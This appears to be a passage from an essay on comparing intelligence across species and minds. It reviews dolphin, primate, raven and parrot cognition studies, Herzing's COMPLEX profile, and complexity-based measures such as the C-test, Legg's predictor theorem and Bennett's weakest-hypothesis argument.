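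A third proposal is that dolphins need large brains for echolocation, locating objects by the echoes of their own clicks. Mortensen and colleagues found as many neurons in the pilot whale's main visual area as in its main hearing area, about 2.3 billion each, and took this as tentative evidence against the proposal. However, they had to rely on maps of the bottlenose dolphin's brain for the borders of these areas.

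The heat and social explanations could both be true. Brain tissue that produces heat can also process information, and a brain that first grew for warmth could later have become useful for other things. Measuring a living dolphin's intelligence requires behavioural tests, since it can't be inferred from either explanation.

### Sentences, mirrors and names

*Comprehension of Sentences by Bottlenosed Dolphins* (Herman, Richards and Wolz, 1984) describes how Louis Herman's laboratory in Hawaii taught two dolphins artificial languages. Phoenix learned one made of computer-generated sounds, and Akeakamai learned one made of hand and arm gestures. Both dolphins carried out instructions of two to five words, including new combinations of familiar words.

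In Akeakamai's language, the destination came first, so "person surfboard fetch" meant "take the surfboard to the person", and "surfboard person fetch" meant the reverse. With six objects in the pool, a dolphin that understood only "fetch" and guessed the rest would choose the right object and destination once in 30 attempts on average.

The experiments show that dolphins can combine symbols by rule, but they don't show that this ability requires a dolphin's brain. California sea lions have an EQ of only about 1.4, yet Ronald Schusterman and colleagues taught a similar gestural language to one named Rocky, who also followed instructions in which the order of the gestures mattered. Schusterman and Robert Gisiner argued in 1988 that both species had learned conditional rules, such as "if two objects are named, bring the second to the first", and that words like "sentence" and "grammar" suggested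 more than the results showed.

Researchers use mirror tests to check whether an animal recognises itself. In *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (2001), Diana Reiss and Lori Marino tested two dolphins at the New York Aquarium. They drew on the dolphins' bodies with a non-toxic marker, or pretended to with a marker filled with water, then watched them at a mirror. The dolphins positioned themselves to expose the marked places to the mirror. In 2018, Morrison and Reiss reported that one young dolphin had begun using a mirror to examine itself at seven months, earlier than most children do.

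A chimpanzee that sees a mark on its forehead in a mirror can touch it, but a dolphin has no hands, so researchers have to judge from its posture what it is looking at. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, also passed the mirror test by trying to scrape off a mark they could see only in a mirror. Either these fish recognise themselves or an animal can pass the test without much self-awareness, and in both cases a pass is weak evidence that dolphins belong near the top of a scale of intelligence.

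The evidence for memory is stronger. Each bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle, a distinctive call that works somewhat like a name. In *Decades-long social memory in bottlenose dolphins* (2013), Jason Bruck played recordings of these whistles to dolphins at six facilities that had exchanged animals for breeding. He played strangers' whistles until the dolphins lost interest, then played a former companion's whistle. The dolphins responded more strongly to the whistles of former companions, even after long separations. One female, Bailey, responded to the whistle of Allie, whom she had last lived with more than 20 years earlier.

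At the time, this was the longest social memory demonstrated in a non-human animal. In 2023 Lewis and colleagues reported that a bonobo looked longer at pictures of relatives she had not seen for about 26 years than at pictures of strangers. Such records depend on which animals happen to have lived apart for long enough, so they are a poor basis for ranking species.

Recent work has found more structure in dolphin communication. Sayigh and colleagues reported in 2023 that 19 wild mothers in Florida raised the highest pitch of their signature whistles and widened their range when their calves were present, much as people do when they talk to babies. In a 2025 study of the same population, Sayigh and colleagues identified 22 other types of whistle that several dolphins shared. One may serve as an alarm, and another may be a response to something unexpected. That year, Google and the Wild Dolphin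 Project announced DolphinGemma, an AI model that learns to predict sequences of dolphin sounds. Predicting the sounds does not establish what they mean, and nobody has yet shown that dolphins combine whistles into sentences of their own.

### Are dolphins special?

Justin Gregg, who studies dolphin communication, argued in *Are Dolphins Really Smart?* (2013) that the evidence does not fully support dolphins' reputation for intelligence. Dolphins are capable animals, but many of the abilities that made them famous also occur in species that few people consider especially intelligent, and Gregg found no good evidence for a dolphin language. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün took a similar view in the 2014 commentary *Is Dolphin Cognition Special?*, which compared dolphins with other mammals and with birds.

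Dolphins also have notable failures. Human infants eventually learn to follow an object that someone moves while it is hidden inside a container, which is the last stage of understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. According to Mortensen and colleagues, Manger cited dolphins' lack of this ability as evidence against their special status. Macphail would have asked whether the test suited dolphins, since they have no hands to put one object inside another and may rarely see anything carried in a container.

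Sceptics have good reason to doubt the popular claim that dolphins are second only to humans in intelligence. Sea lions, fish and bonobos match them on one test or another, and no one has found a broad set of tasks on which dolphins beat all other animals. But these comparisons do not show that dolphins are average. A dolphin and a wrasse can both pass a mirror test and still differ greatly in other ways, and most of the results come from one or two trained dolphins, often tested with procedures designed only for them. MacLean and colleagues tested no whales or dolphins, and Dunbar and Shultz list dolphins among the social animals that might show self-control if tested for it.

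## Apes, ravens and children: the same tests for different species

Results from tests made only for dolphins are hard to compare with results from other animals. Giving several species the same test battery avoids this problem, at least in principle. The best-known is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig developed to find out what sets people apart from other apes.

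### Chimpanzees, orangutans and toddlers

The battery has 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world, such as finding food after someone has moved the cup that hides it, choosing the larger of two amounts, or telling from a rattle which cup is full. The other six are social, such as copying a demonstrated solution to a puzzle, following a pointing finger, or working out what a person is trying but failing to do.

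In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the battery to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, which limited how much their results could depend on knowledge passed down by other people. The table shows the average share of correct responses. "Theory of mind" means understanding what others see, want or believe.

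| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Average of physical scales | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Average of social scales | 74% | 36% | 33% |

In the table, the children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks but scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general ability, with better memory and faster learning, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these to learn their other skills from their culture. On this account, much of an adult's lead over a chimpanzee in arithmetic or engineering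 comes from an early difference in the pattern of abilities, which culture then amplifies.

Each group did better than the other on some tests. The chimpanzees were better at keeping track of food when cups changed places, adding quantities and using a stick to reach food. Neither group therefore ranks above the other under the partial order described earlier.

But two very short tasks account for much of this pattern. Social learning has only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on that average would fall from 38 percentage points to 20. The stick task has a single trial, which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees but only 23 per cent of the children passed. Without it, the children would be about 5 points ahead on the physical average. Their lead would still be larger in the social tasks, but the contrast would be much weaker.

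Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, physical ones as well as other people's thoughts. When the only clue to the food was whether a cup rattled, the children chose correctly 85 per cent of the time and the chimpanzees 61 per cent. That gap is slightly wider than the one for following pointing and similar social cues (84 against 63 per cent).

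Later studies with the battery found little evidence that other primates can be ranked from less to more intelligent. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees clearly beat macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. According to *The lemur baseline*, lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones. Even close relatives can have different strengths, as *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* found when bonobos did better on theory of mind and chimpanzees did better on tools and physical causes.

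### Ravens succeed and parrots guess

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, so birds are a harder test of whether one battery can serve many species. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted 15 of the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens, which pecked at a cup to choose it. The birds took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, but one refused to continue during the second round.

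The ravens did worse than chimpanzees and orangutans on the spatial tasks, slightly worse on causality and some of the communication tasks, and about the same on quantities and theory of mind. Their scores did not change significantly between 4 and 16 months of age, which suggests that practice did not inflate them much. Pika and colleagues take the stable scores as evidence that ravens' abilities develop very early.

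A year earlier, *Primate cognition test battery in parrots* (Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues, 2019) had reported what looks like the opposite result. All four parrot species tested performed at chance level throughout. The sample was larger than the ravens', with 29 macaws of three species and eight African grey parrots, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. Some individuals did well on single tasks, but the species did not differ from one another. The same species had done much better in earlier experiments.

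Yet the parrots scored significantly lower than primates on only one of the battery's scales. If the battery barely distinguishes chimpanzees from birds that seem to be guessing, matching a chimpanzee on it is a modest achievement. On social learning, for example, Pika and colleagues found no significant difference between ravens and apes, but their statistical model implies success rates of roughly 2 per cent for ravens, 6 per cent for chimpanzees and 4 per cent for orangutans. All three species nearly always failed, so the task could not have shown which was better.

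The ravens were also tested by two experimenters who had raised them by hand. The parrots were tested by fourteen people, none of whom had raised them and four of whom were strangers to them. Scoring rules can also affect results. In the cylinder test of self-control, researchers usually count any touch of the cylinder's wall as a failure. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* also reports scores under a rule that counts a touch as a failure only if the bird aimed it at the food. Under this rule, great green macaws' scores rose from 59 to 77 per cent, but blue-headed macaws' scores rose only from 33 to 36 per cent.

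The parrots' failures are therefore weaker evidence than the ravens' successes, which show that a bird can solve several of these problems. The failures show mainly that the procedure did not work for parrots, and Krasheninnikova's team doubts that the battery suits comparisons between distantly related species. The procedure may also explain the ravens' poor spatial scores, since wild ravens hide food and have to find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food, which could have distracted them.

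### Ranking primates on one factor

Giving every species the same battery is expensive, so some researchers have looked for a general factor in existing data. They treat each species, or group of species, as a single case, whereas in studies of *g* in a colony of rats, each case is one rat.

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, collected laboratory results for 24 genera of non-human primates, a genus being a group of closely related species. The results came from 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem, including reversal learning, detours and finding the odd one out. Because different procedures produce different kinds of score, Deaner's team used only the order in which the genera finished. Their model assumes that this order reflects an underlying performance, *Z*:

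*Z* = *θ* + *η* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the general ability of the genus, *η* is any special talent it has for that kind of problem, and *ε* is random error. The values of *η* would be large if primates were specialists, but none was statistically significant. With *θ* alone, the model correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera (85 per cent), and adding *η* did not improve its predictions. The great apes had the highest general ability.

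An accuracy of 85 per cent is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but it probably overstates the model's power, because the model was predicting the same results used to fit it. Deaner and colleagues also included only procedures that had revealed a difference between genera, and none of the tasks was social. They argue that poor eyesight or clumsy hands cannot explain the whole pattern, because the animals first had to master the basic task of uncovering food. Individual procedures could still give misleading results. In one experiment, macaques beat all three great apes, but the objects were inside transparent plastic boxes, which researchers later found very distracting for some species.

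The numbers in this ranking are weak evidence of how far apart the genera are in ability, because the procedures supply only an order and the spacing depends on the model's assumption that general ability follows a bell curve across genera. As with the rats' factor scores, a score of zero means average ability rather than none.

*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) used observations of 62 species instead of experiments, so no animal had to cooperate with a test. Reader and his colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an earlier collection.

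Raw counts would favour popular animals. Chimpanzees might have many reports of tool use simply because so many people watch chimpanzees. Reader's team therefore fitted a line relating the number of reports to the number of articles published about each species, and scored each species by its distance from the line. Suppose the line predicts two reports of tool use for every 100 articles. A species with 500 articles and 16 reports has 6 more than expected, while one with 50 articles and 3 reports has 2 more. The first still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 13 reports to 4. (Strictly, the distance is at right angles to the line, which hardly affects this example.)

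Species still differ after the correction. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96 per cent of recorded tool use among non-human primates, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*. Their corrected rates are two to five standard deviations above the average.

All five corrected counts correlated with one another, and the first component explained 65 per cent of the variance, compared with about 40 per cent in the mouse batteries. However, the correction can create some correlation, because if the number of articles understates how much people have watched a species, all five of its scores will be too high. Reader and colleagues considered this and other possible distortions and report that the associations remained strong.

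The species' scores on this factor also correlated with brain volume and with performance in laboratory learning tests, so two different methods largely agree. Apes again scored highest, about one and a half standard deviations above the average species. Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians did not differ significantly from one another, and high scores had evolved separately at least four times, in great apes, macaques, baboons and capuchins. Primates seem to differ in something general, but their ranking does not follow the old ladder, since a capuchin can outscore many monkeys that are more closely related to humans.

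Researchers have also counted innovations in hundreds of bird species, according to *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010). Putting birds and primates on one scale would still require deciding how many innovations by a crow equal one by a monkey. Neither of the two primate rankings includes humans.

### Is the human difference one of degree or kind?

In 2024, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended a version of Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree. They argue that human intelligence arose because the brain became able to process more information and share more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. Abilities that look like separate human inventions would then result from this greater capacity.

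Nested sequences show how this could work. To close the brackets in "( [ { } ] )" in the right order, a reader has to remember every open bracket, so each extra level adds one more item to remember. An animal that can remember only one or two items will fail at three levels even if it has grasped the rule. In a 2020 experiment by a team that included Cantlon and Piantadosi, children and adults spontaneously arranged symbols in a nested order. Monkeys did so only with additional training, as one might expect if they have the ability but less memory capacity.

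The toddlers' results in Leipzig's first study are a problem for this theory, because greater capacity should have helped them with physical tasks too. Defenders of the theory could reply that a two-year-old's capacity is still close to a chimpanzee's, but they would then have to explain why the toddlers did better on social tasks. Perhaps those tasks require more information, such as another person's view of a scene as well as one's own. Testing this guess would require measuring how much information each task demands.

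In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a difference in kind between human and animal minds. They accept that animals can learn relations they can see, such as one object being larger than another. But in their view, only humans can reason about the roles that things play in a relation, regardless of how the things look. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to sort displays of 16 icons into "all the same" and "all different", but they do much worse when a display has only two icons. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals judge how varied a display looks and have no abstract idea of sameness.

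Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in 2022 that humans differ from other animals in their use of symbols. In their account, people encode what they see and hear as short mental programs, so a pattern with a short description is easier to remember. The idea is close to Kolmogorov complexity, except that the programs are in the brain's own language. It predicts that people find a square easier to process than an irregular four-sided figure, because "four equal sides, four right angles" is a short description. When people looked for the odd one out among six four-sided figures, they made fewer errors with regular ones, and so did young children and adults with little schooling. Baboons that had learned the task showed no such advantage.

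Studies of crows have since weakened both arguments. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows could match a pair of identical items to another identical pair, and a pair of different items to another pair of different items, without training on that task. In 2025 a team from Tübingen reported that carrion crows also find the odd figure more easily among regular shapes. These results show that two proposed signs of a difference in kind between humans and other animals can appear in a bird, though they do not show that crows can reason with symbols as people do in algebra.

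If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the step from chimpanzee to human is an increase in capacity that could continue, and a system with more capacity than a person would belong further along the same scale. That scale would still need a unit. Equal increases in capacity might not bring equal increases in ability, since Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves think that enough extra capacity can produce differences in kind.

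If Penn or Dehaene is right, Yudkowsky's line breaks between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, and nobody could compare the gap between those two with the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Researchers could still build a scale for minds that reason with symbols, and it could extend above the human level. But the scale would begin on the human side of the break, so animals' scores could not help to calibrate it. Another difference in kind, above the human level, would break the line again.

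### Do the tests measure cognition?

All of these arguments depend on tests that few people have checked. Developers of human tests routinely examine whether a test measures the intended ability and whether people get similar scores when they retake it. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that such checks are largely missing for animals. In one exception, researchers retested a group of chimpanzees on 13 of the Leipzig battery's tasks after two years and found that their overall scores were fairly stable.

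Personality and rearing are both sources of error. In the 2007 study, apes that approached new objects and people more quickly did better on the physical tasks, while the children's boldness was unrelated to their scores. Chimpanzees from impoverished conditions do worse at reversal learning, although Schubiger and colleagues also cite a comparison in which mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees did equally well on 13 of the battery's 16 tasks. Colour can also matter within one species, because most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, unlike most females.

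A human tester may be a bigger problem, since only the children were tested by a member of their own species. Young ravens start following another raven's gaze about seven weeks before they start following a person's. Chimpanzees use a person's cues about hidden food better when the person is competing for it than when the person is trying to help, as in the battery's pointing task. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees directing information towards group members who lack it, a social skill that none of the 16 tasks would detect.

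Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no clear effect of using human partners in these social tasks, and that the children were shyer than the apes. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the apes were afraid or uninterested, but it is less convincing about whether the tasks were natural for apes. The 2007 team acknowledges that it chose social tasks for their relevance to human culture.

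The social tasks also probably do not measure a single ability. Pika and colleagues mention a later analysis of the original data on children and chimpanzees that found a separate spatial factor but did not support the division into physical and social cognition. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave 48 great apes six tasks over a year and a half. Using further data from the same apes, they found that scores on the nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with one another, while scores on the social tasks correlated neither with one another nor with the nonsocial scores. An ape's average social score may therefore combine several unrelated skills or consist mostly of noise.

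*Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the apes' individual scores were fairly stable on most tasks, and that their rearing and previous experience of research helped to predict them. It is therefore risky to generalize about a species from a few animals in one zoo. Bohn told the association that nobody has yet built tests specifically to assess the different parts of great ape cognition.

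Laboratories have begun to pool their animals to get larger and more varied samples. ManyPrimates, a collaboration between zoos, sanctuaries and research centres, tested the short-term memory of 421 primates from 41 species and published the results in 2022. Each animal saw food disappear under one of several cups and had to choose a cup after a delay of up to half a minute. Apes did best on average, followed by Old World monkeys, then New World monkeys and lemurs. Similar collaborations now exist for dogs and birds. Pooling reduces the effects of chance and of any one laboratory's habits, but people still design the tasks. Even a large study of a single task gives each species only one score, and comparing minds requires scores for several abilities.

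## Herzing's COMPLEX profile and the idea that intelligence is complexity

In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (2014), the dolphin researcher Denise Herzing tried to score several abilities at once in minds that could never take the same test. She wanted a way to recognise intelligence on other planets, and practised on dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines. Her method, COMPLEX ("COmplexity of Markers for Profiling Life in EXobiology"), has five dimensions with four attributes each.

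| Dimension | Attributes |
|---|---|
| EQ and other brain measures | brain-to-body ratio, density of neurons, neural specialisations, folding |
| Communication signals | senses used, natural repertoire, information content, symbols or coordination |
| Individual complexity | personality, role of the individual, leadership, flexibility of roles |
| Social complexity | group living, alliances, variation in networks, culture |
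| Interspecies interaction | natural dealings with other species, altruism towards them, sensory gap to humans, ability to take on another species' ways |

Experts on each group rated every attribute from 1 to 10, so a group could get up to 40 points in each dimension. One group, which Herzing does not name, got 39 points for its brain, 25 for signals, 7 for individual complexity, 30 for social complexity and 28 for interspecies interaction.

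Each group's scores formed a different shape when plotted on five axes. Dolphins scored medium to high on all five dimensions. Octopuses scored high on brain and signals but low on the other three, partly because they live alone. Bees scored high on signals and social complexity and low on the rest. Microbes did well on social complexity and interspecies interaction, and machines did well on brain, signals and social complexity.

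These shapes summarise expert opinion, not measurements. Herzing thanks seven people for help with the scoring, an average of fewer than two per group if each rated only one. The paper does not report how well the raters agreed. Since specialists rated their own groups, an 8 from a bee expert may not mean the same as an 8 from a dolphin expert. An attribute got a zero if there were no data or the expert felt unqualified to judge it. Adding that zero to the total treats a missing score as a lack of ability, so three 8s and a missing score make 24 points, the same as four 6s.

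The choice of attributes also favours some ways of life. A solitary octopus loses points on leadership and alliances no matter how well it solves problems. One attribute refers to the difference between a species' senses and ours. Herzing concedes that the criteria did not necessarily minimise human bias, and recommends more raters and larger datasets.

Complexity can refer to a brain, to behaviour, to an environment or to the problems that a mind can solve, and one of these can be high while another is low. The idea that intelligence is a form of complexity, which the method's name suggests, therefore does not by itself provide a single quantity that could replace all five dimensions.

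### Complex brains and complex behaviour

A brain can be complex in its folding, its number of neurons or its variety of structures, and these measures can rank species differently. Crows would score low on folding because their brains are largely smooth, but members of the crow family do about as well as great apes on the cylinder test of self-control.

Complicated behaviour is no better a guide to intelligence. A tumbling *E. coli* follows a path so irregular that an exact description would be very long, while a dolphin's straight path to a hidden fish can be described in a few words. Complexity is a poor guide for signals too, because pure static contains more information, in the technical sense, than any patterned message.

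### Complex environments

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in a 1996 book that minds exist because environments are complex. The first chapter, *Naturalism and teleology*, states this environmental complexity thesis: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to ..." Complexity here means variety, or heterogeneity, and a later chapter, *Complex individuals, complex populations*, applies the same sense to organisms. A pond where predators come and go is more complex in this sense than one where nothing changes.

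Variety alone does not require a mind, because an animal can rely on a defence that works whatever happens, such as poison. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when sensing benefits an animal. In its main example, a jellyfish can either flee all the time or put resources into a sensor and flee only when it seems to detect a predator. The sensor can give a false alarm, which wastes energy, or miss a predator, which may be fatal.

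Turner and colleagues define complexity, γ, as the cost of false alarms divided by the cost of missed predators, with each cost weighted by how often the situation arises. If γ is close to 0, predators matter so much that fleeing is nearly always the right choice. If it is close to 1, both errors matter about equally. The sensor pays for itself when:

γ Φ(*x* + *y*/2) − Φ(*x* − *y*/2) > κ*y*

*y* is how well the sensor distinguishes predators from harmless events, κ is what the animal loses by running the sensor, and *x* is the animal's bias, which is negative if it flees readily. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If κ is zero, an unbiased jellyfish with a poor sensor (*y* = 1) benefits only if γ is above 0.45. A better sensor (*y* = 2) lowers this threshold to 0.19. But the jellyfish can keep the poor sensor and flee at slighter cues (*x* = −1), which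 lowers the threshold to 0.22. Complexity favours cognition in this model, as Godfrey-Smith proposed, but cognition can also evolve in a fairly regular environment if the animal has the right bias.

In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon finds support for the thesis in bacteria. Microbiologists already accept that species with more signalling proteins, which Galperin counted for the "bacterial IQ", tend to face more complex surroundings. Lyon adds that the number of proteins is not always a reliable sign of complex behaviour. In *The animal sensorimotor organization*, Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) doubt that the thesis can explain how animal bodies first came to be organised as they are. In a reply to these critics, Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis but regretted tying it to a broader divide between explanations based on factors outside the organism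 and those based on factors inside it.

Even if the thesis is right, it explains what cognition is for but doesn't provide a way to score intelligence. Turner and colleagues point out that complexity depends partly on the animal, because a change in the environment matters only if it changes which action is best. A pond with predators may be complex for a jellyfish that can flee but simple for an animal that can't respond to them. Comparing a bee's environment with a bat's would require a common measure of all the differences that matter to each.

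### Complex problems

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by measuring the complexity of problems instead. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado did this in 1998 with the C-test, in which the subject has to continue a series of letters. The difficulty of a series is its Kt complexity, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It is the lowest value, among all programs that generate the series, of:

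length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs)

A 10-bit program that runs for 8 steps gives 13, and a 9-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives 19. If these were the only programs for a series, its difficulty would be 13. The measure is closely related to the effort of finding the answer, because a systematic search that gives shorter programs more running time takes at most about 2 to the power of Kt steps. Each extra bit doubles this limit.

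A series also needs a single reasonable continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives "a, b, b, c, c" as a series that fails this requirement. The next letter is c if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, but it is d if every letter after a appears twice.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the formula for the total score:

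score = Σ *h*ᵉ × (share of series of difficulty *h* solved)

The sum runs over all difficulty levels, and the exponent *e* sets how much extra weight harder levels get. If *e* is 0, the score works like the capability measure described earlier for rats, so a person who solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder ties with one who solves half the series at every level up to 8. If *e* is 1, the first person scores 10 and the second scores 18. The ranking therefore depends on a weight that people have to choose.

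People who took the C-test did worse on more complex series and gave few correct answers from about difficulty 8 upward. Their results correlated with their IQ scores. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test by then. It also reports the criticism that the test is static, because the subject makes predictions but never has to interact with an environment.

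Extending the test to actions is not straightforward, because a complex environment can have a simple solution. A maze with a thousand random turns needs a long description, but a walker can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed basing difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable solution rather than the complexity of the environment.

The original C-test measured complexity with a minimal computer that had no built-in information about the world. The 2026 version replaces it with a language model and counts a rule as short if the model assigns its wording a high probability. A rule such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" therefore counts as fairly simple. Twelve AI models took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The hardest questions were about 190 bits above the difficulty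 the strongest model could handle.

Hernández-Orallo regards these bits as a ratio scale. However, the number of bits depends on which language model is used, and such models learn from human culture. A series of countries may be easy for a person and meaningless to a raven, so the new version is less suitable than the old one for comparing species.

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) defines a goal's difficulty as *C*/*Q*, where *C* is the goal's complexity, meaning the least information needed to achieve it, and *Q* is the agent's expected ability on goals of that kind. A goal with a complexity of 20 has a difficulty of 2 for an agent with an ability of 10, but 0.5 for one with an ability of 40.

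Hochberg scores performance, *I*, by how well the agent solves each step and how well it plans the route. Adjusted for difficulty, the score becomes:

adjusted score = *C* × *I* / *Q*²

If two agents perform equally well on the same goal, the one with half the expected ability scores four times as high. The formula therefore measures performance relative to expectations rather than capability itself. Hochberg also gives a version that uses the same benchmark for every agent, partly because *Q* may be impossible to estimate for a particular agent.

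### Why powerful predictors must be complex

An agent that can solve complex problems might itself be simple, just as a short program can print a long, intricate pattern. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that this has a limit. Legg defined a predictor as a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence once it has made its last mistake. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

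According to Legg's theorem, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a fixed number of bits. The proof builds an infinite sequence that defeats a given predictor. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier digits, so every guess is wrong.

A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, this sequence, which it cannot learn, must be more complex than *n*. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least about *n*.

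Legg also showed that little more than *n* bits are enough. The predictor can run all programs up to *n* bits long side by side and copy one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop producing digits, so the predictor has to store how many keep going, which takes about *n* bits.

Legg's theorem leads to a result like Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose mathematicians could prove, for some very large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. A short program could then check all possible proofs one by one until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program would need only the rules of proof and the number *n*, and even a million takes just 20 bits to write down. The predictor would then have a description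 far shorter than *n*, which Legg's theorem rules out, so no such proof can exist.

Beyond some level of complexity, therefore, powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg estimates that this level is around 1,000 bits.

These results are less relevant to brains than they may seem. Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn any sequence, however complex, as long as the sequence's first *n* digits can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. Only sequences that are even slower to compute require complex predictors. The first hundred digits of such a sequence could take more than 10³⁰ steps to compute, so no animal will ever need to predict one. The short predictor is also too slow to be practical, because it tries an exponentially growing number of programs. Brains have to predict quickly and from limited data,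 which may well require great complexity, but Legg's theorem does not prove that it does.

### Complexity without intelligence

The converse of the theorem is false. A string of a million coin tosses is highly complex but does nothing. A program that uses the tosses as its first million guesses and then guesses 0 forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but it can learn only sequences that end in unbroken zeros. A tiny program that always guesses 0 learns exactly the same sequences.

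Complex problems are not always hard, either. Legg's example is a long random string followed by endless zeros, which is very complex, yet the tiny program learns it. If the random digits never stop, no predictor can do better than chance, so the problem cannot distinguish a strong predictor from a weak one. The 2026 C-test excludes such items by requiring each item's rule to be shorter than a list of its terms.

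### Short hypotheses or weak ones?

Intelligence might instead have more to do with simplicity. Under Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, a learner should choose the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Many researchers have therefore treated the ability to compress data as a sign of intelligence, and the universal intelligence measure gives simpler environments more weight.

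Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the least. "All things are blue crabs" is short but far from weak, because almost any observation would refute it.

In Bennett's formal system, a statement is a set of elements from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of elements in it, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain all of them. In one example, two hypotheses fit the known cases, and the longer one is weaker. The hypothesis {j, k} has a length of 2 and a weakness of 4, while {z} has a length of 1 and a weakness of 2.

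If all tasks are equally likely, a weaker hypothesis is more likely to work in new cases. Suppose there are 10 possible answers outside the cases already seen, and any combination of them could turn out to be correct. This gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible tasks. A hypothesis that allows 7 of the 10 answers is compatible with 2⁷, or 128, of these tasks, so its chance of success is 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 2 for a hypothesis that allows 9.

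Bennett also compared the two strategies on binary addition and multiplication, with four digits of input and four of output. A program received some of the 16 possible cases and had to reconstruct the full set. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Cases seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
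| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Choosing the weakest hypothesis helped a lot when the program had seen most of the cases, but made almost no difference for addition when it had seen only six cases. The problems were also tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how the strategies compare on larger ones.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) adds that the length of a hypothesis depends on the language. In a language with a separate word for every possible rule, all rules are one word long, so preferring short rules doesn't help to choose between them. Simple hypotheses still tend to work well in practice, which Bennett attributes to confounding. People picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people because of their injuries, not because of the ambulance. Similarly, short hypotheses succeed because they tend to be weak. Brains and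 computers have limited vocabularies, and evolution and engineers tend to give short forms to weak rules because these are useful in many situations.

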